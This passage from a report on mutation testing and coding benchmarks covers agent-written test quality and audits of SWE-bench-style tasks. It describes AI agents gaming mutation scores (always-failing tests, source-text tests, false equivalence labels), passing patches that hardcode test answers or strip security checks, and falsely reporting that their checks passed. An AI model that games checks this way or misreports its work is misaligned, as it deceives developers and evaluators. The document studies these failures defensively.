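| Join overlapping intervals but not touching ones | Survives | Survives |
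| Sort by start only | Survives | Survives |

Keeping the later end brings back the original fault, which `test_overlap` misses. Neither test detects the missing sort, because both list their intervals in order. A test that lists [2,6) before [1,3) would kill that mutant.

Sorting by start only makes no difference to the output for any input. Such a mutant is called equivalent, and no fair test can kill it. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) therefore defines the score as

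mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The mutant that leaves touching intervals separate changes the output but still meets the specification, so it should not count either. That leaves three real faults. `test_overlap` kills one of them, for a score of 33 percent. Adding the nested test raises the score to 67 percent, and adding the unsorted input raises it to 100 percent.

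If an agent had to kill every mutant that changes the output, it could add a test requiring [1,3) and [3,6) to be merged into [1,6). The mutation score would be perfect, but the suite would reject correct code that leaves the two intervals separate.

In the earlier formula for the value of a pass, *d* is the share of wrong programs that a suite catches. A mutation score estimates *d*, but the estimate is good only if tests that detect small artificial faults also detect programmers' real mistakes. Software engineers call this assumption the coupling hypothesis, and decades of research partly support it.

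Mutation testing does not catch misreadings of the specification, because it treats the existing program's behaviour as correct. If an agent misread "half-open" in both the function and its tests, the suite could still kill every mutant.

### How strong agents' tests are

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by giving agents only a written specification. The benchmark has 165 applications with an average of 74 mutants each, and every mutant violates one requirement. The agents wrote a test suite for each application and, in a separate experiment, the application itself.

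| Model | Mutants killed (%) | Tests that accept the reference program (%) | Reference tests its own program passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 96.1 | 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6 | 78.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3 | 74.1 | 65.4 |

The better agents understood the specifications well enough to write mostly correct tests and programs, but their tests missed about half or more of the faults. Giving them the reference program to run did not raise the scores. In one task, a command had to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignored all but the first. Opus 5 tested the command with two paths and caught the fault, while Sol tested it with one and missed it. Sol's suites were about 80 percent smaller than the reference suites. More reasoning raised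 Sol's score from 31.3 to 46.5 percent, at about five times the cost.

If a suite caught 55.5 percent of wrong programs, a pass would raise a 70 percent chance that the code is correct to 84 percent. But these mutants are harder to catch than many real mistakes. Egashira and colleagues refined them to break as little else as possible, and 73 percent of them fail only one reference test.

Agents' tests seem to do better on ordinary mutants and when the agents can read the code. Pasternak and colleagues removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and asked Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to replace them. On average, each agent's suites killed more mutants than the originals. The advantage was smaller on larger projects, where Codex's suites were about as good as the human ones.

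Much of the advantage came from writing more tests. Claude Code wrote over seven times as many as the human developers, but its tests covered an average of 2.2 lines each, compared with 8.5 for human tests. Codex was the exception, with 11.6 lines per test. In 11 percent of the 675 Codex runs, the finished suite contained a bad oracle. Sometimes the agent had recognised that the code's behaviour was wrong but kept a test that expected it. A test that expects wrong behaviour can kill mutants just as well as a correct one.

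Agents' translations of tests are less reliable. When the three agents translated 50 projects' tests from C++ to Rust, the new suites killed fewer mutants than the originals in 55 percent of cases. A team that has an agent port both a program and its tests should therefore measure the translated suite again.

### Using surviving mutants to write better tests

A surviving mutant shows a developer or an agent exactly what the suite fails to detect. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for four Python modules, then gave it the surviving mutants and asked for tests to kill them. The extra tests killed an average of 78 percent of the survivors. With only four modules, the 95 percent interval ran from 59 to 94 percent.

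Meta has used a similar method on a much larger scale. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks a language model to plant faults relevant to a concern such as privacy. The system keeps the faults that existing tests miss, and a second model call tries to discard equivalent mutants. It then writes tests that pass on the original code and fail on the mutant.

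From 10,795 classes, the system produced 9,095 mutants that survived the existing tests. It judged that 4,660 of them behaved differently from the original code, and it wrote 571 new tests. Engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed, though they considered only 36 percent relevant to privacy. Keeping only the tests that increased line coverage would have discarded 277 of the 571, even though each of those 277 caught a fault that the existing tests missed.

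When the model called a mutant equivalent, it was right 79 percent of the time, but it found only 47 percent of the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95 and 96 percent respectively, partly because a quarter of the mutants differed from the original only in trivial ways.

Because those tests have to pass on the current code, they cannot reveal existing faults. A newer system at Meta looks for bugs in a proposed change. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, explain how it works:

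1. A model infers what the change is meant to do and lists ways it could go wrong.
2. It turns each risk into a mutant of the old code.
3. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutants.
4. The system runs these tests on the proposed change and investigates any that fail.

A failure may mean only that the engineer intended to change the behaviour, so automatic assessors filter the results. Meta asked engineers about 41 of the remaining failures, and they confirmed eight as bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers could dismiss a false alarm in only a few minutes, so the system is useful to them. But an agent that had to pass all 41 tests would have undone many intended changes.

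### How an agent could inflate a mutation score

An agent rewarded for a high mutation score can game that score too. The crudest way is to write a test like `test_impossible`, which fails on every program and so appears to kill every mutant. Egashira and colleagues prevent this by counting only tests that pass on the reference program. They run each test three times on that program and discard any with inconsistent results, because a test that fails at random will sometimes seem to kill a mutant.

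An agent could get around this rule by testing the program's text instead of its behaviour:

```python
import inspect

def test_source():
    source = inspect.getsource(merge_intervals)
    assert "max(merged[-1][1], end)" in source
```

This test passes on the repaired function and kills both mutants that keep the wrong end. A test that compared the whole source with a stored copy would kill every mutant of the function, including the equivalent ones, but it would also reject any correct function written differently. A developer can therefore detect such a test by running the suite on another correct solution.

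The agent could also label surviving mutants as equivalent when they are hard to kill, or choose mutants that crash. Most runners count a crash as a kill, so a suite with no assertions can still score well. Someone other than the agent should therefore choose the mutants, approve any exclusions and count crashes separately.

The same method can test a verifier. Hill wrote a program that checks published results against the data behind them. An outside engineer submitted a false result of 9,999 where the data supported only 3, and replaced the data file with a file containing only `null`. The program found nothing to compare, so it accepted the result.

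After fixing this, Hill deleted the program's rejection statements one at a time. For 75 of the 112 statements, no test failed. Tests added for four newly found faults caught none of those 75 deletions. Writing a test for each kind of rejection raised the share of deletions the tests caught from 33 to 94 percent. Hill's own measuring tools also failed, and one reported a perfect score while measuring nothing. The study covers only one project, which Hill developed, but any team can try deleting the checks in its grader.

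### Wrong patches that benchmarks accepted

Benchmarks provide large collections of patches that passed independent tests, so researchers can check how many were wrong. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generated extra tests for SWE-bench and ran them on agents' patches and the official fixes. When the results differed, two people investigated.

One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing values in its inputs, `x` and `y`. The official test had missing values in both. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately, then raised an error if the two no longer had the same length. It passed the official test but failed when only `x` had a missing value.

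Yu and colleagues found 36 SWE-bench tasks with insufficient tests, as well as faults in the code that reads the test logs. If a log entry ran over two lines, for example, the code could treat a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting both problems revealed 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as passes, 176 on its Lite version and 169 on Verified. The corrections affected 41 percent of the entries on the Lite leaderboard and 24 percent on the Verified leaderboard.

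*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined accepted patches from three tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the official fix changed. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8 percent of the accepted patches failed. They then had a model write tests to distinguish each patch from the official fix, and 29.6 percent of the patches behaved differently.

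A different patch can still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 28.6 percent of them to be certainly incorrect. One of these was meant to fix a bug that made SymPy reject valid coordinates as imaginary in a particular mode. The agent switched off the check in that mode, so SymPy also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. The researchers estimated that wrong patches had inflated the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

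A more thorough search finds more weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) had models write patches meant to pass a task's tests without solving the task. A task counted as hackable if such a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 22.4 percent of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 hacked an average of 57.8 percent. Both models could see some of the tests and part of the official fix.

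The comparison with the official fix was necessary because when Sonnet 5.5 could not see that fix, it wrote the same one in 31 percent of its successful "exploits". The 57.8 percent also includes differences that may be harmless. On 21.8 percent of tasks, the difference appeared on an input that the issue described.

These figures measure how much wrong code could pass the tests, which can be far more than agents actually submit. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the DeepSWE leaderboard and found that 12, or 0.9 percent, were wrong.

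Weak tests also let wrong patches into training data. Rajan checked 873 of the passing runs that other researchers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4 percent, the patch gave a different result from the official fix on a case the issue described. A model reviewer judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes, with estimates from 6.4 to 10.5 percent depending on the reviews used. No person reviewed these judgements. One patch recognised the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a table, and another removed security checks from a login service.

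Repairing weak tests automatically can produce tests that reject correct code. When Rajan asked a model to write tests that would block the exploits, 61.9 percent of them failed on the official fix. Without that fix as a check, a model judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A new test should therefore be added to the suite only if the correct program passes it and the wrong one fails it.

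### Correct patches that benchmarks rejected

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of the implementation that the task did not mention. The tests for one change to the code checker Pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used another name failed.
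- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked features that the description left out. One SymPy fix had resolved three issues, and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems.

OpenAI had chosen tasks that were difficult for its model, so the rate of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16 percent of the 500, and the tasks it did not cover may include more.

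Unfair tests also favour models that were trained on the answers. The tests for one task in the web framework Django required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not require. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that version 4.1 had introduced the parameter. Passing such a task is evidence of memory more than of programming skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July it had audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final decisions, identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4 percent), while experienced engineers identified 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers named weak tests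 as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the pipeline, so automated audits may be worse at finding tests that accept incorrect code.

To produce SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and retired 89, which means that 480 of the original 731 needed attention:

| Main defect | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup could decide the result regardless of the solution | 228 | 19 |
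| The tests required something the instruction did not state | 119 | 22 |
| The tests missed part of the change or checked incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The instruction gave away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The instruction implied that an application with an unreadable name should be listed by its folder name, `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. The researchers added the missing rule to the instruction. They did not change tests to match instructions. If a test depended on how the official fix was written, they retired the task, because explaining the requirement would have revealed the solution.

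Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the reported problems. To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the official fix. The researchers kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check for missing requirements because the second engineer cannot fill gaps from memory.

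The repairs also changed agents' results. The researchers compared results on 27 tasks before and after the instructions were repaired. Before the repair, every agent setup had failed the same 18 tasks. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18, so flaws in the benchmark had apparently caused most of the failures.

Weak tests remained because the engineers wrote no new tests, apart from adding one assertion. They could remove a task with weak tests but could rarely strengthen the tests. When Rajan attacked 100 of V2's 642 tasks, the tests for 23 of them accepted a wrong patch. One such patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. V2 does not let agents see the tests, and the attacker had seen them in one of its two attempts at each task. The result still shows that fixing unfair tests does not make a suite strong.

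### Minimum checks for a test suite

Before a developer relies on a suite, it should give the right verdict on several programs. For `merge_intervals`, these could be:

| Program | Required verdict | Likely problem if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired function | Pass | The tests or the environment reject correct code |
| The original function, with no changes | Fail | The tests do not check the repair |
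| `slow_merge`, which works differently | Pass | The tests depend on one implementation |
| A correct function that leaves touching intervals separate | Pass | The tests require more than the specification |
| A function that always returns an empty list | Fail | The tests do not check coverage of the input points |

A protected run also needs the first two checks, and V2 passes both on every task. However, they don't detect a test that requires the name `get_annotation` or one that accepts a table of 16 answers. Finding such problems requires running the tests on other correct solutions and on plausible wrong ones.

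For a rule such as `valid`, a developer can also alter correct outputs and see whether the rule rejects them. Rajan tested the graders of 40 scientific tasks this way, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows, and five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations of those values were missing.

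Some requirements also need a person to try the software. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *GameSWE*, a benchmark of modifications to 12 commercial games. After the first two checks, a person played through each task to confirm that its description and tests matched what happened in the game. They kept 150 of 250 candidates.

A developer should repeat the checks as agents improve. Luo and colleagues found that blocking a known exploit could leave the same hidden answer accessible by another route. So after each repair, they replay the exploit, confirm that honest solutions still pass, and have agents attempt the task again. If no agent passes honestly, they do not consider the task ready.

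### Whether people would accept the code

A suite can pass all these checks and still accept code that its users would reject. In GameSWE, the agents could not run the games while they worked. In at least 31 percent of the failed attempts, the agent reported that its own checks had passed, but the modification did not work in the real game. Often the agent had called functions that the game did not provide, or had written correct code that the game never ran.

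Maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, also care about things that tests seldom measure. *Research Update* (August 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared test results with manual review. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, including the property-testing library Hypothesis. It passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38 percent of its runs.

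METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to merge, meaning to become part of the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests:

| Problem | Submissions that passed the tests (of 4) |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of the new code | 4 |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 3 |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 3 |
| Code that was hard to read or maintain, or had similar problems | 2 |
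| Main function missing or incorrect | 1 |

Those four would take a person an estimated 26 minutes on average to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks originally took. The code that passed the tests was therefore useful but unfinished. The sample is tiny, the model is old, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers. Both projects also have stricter standards than many others. A team can automate some of the missing checks, such as those for formatting and types, but someone still has to judge whether the code will be easy to maintain.

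A team can estimate how often its tests pass unacceptable changes by choosing passing changes at random and asking a maintainer whether to merge them. If 10 percent of passing changes were unacceptable, a random sample of 30 would have about a 4 percent chance (0.9^30) of containing none of them. Thirty acceptances in a row are therefore good evidence that the maintainer would reject fewer than one passing change in ten. If the maintainer rejects one, the reason shows whether the team needs a new test, a clearer specification or continued human review.
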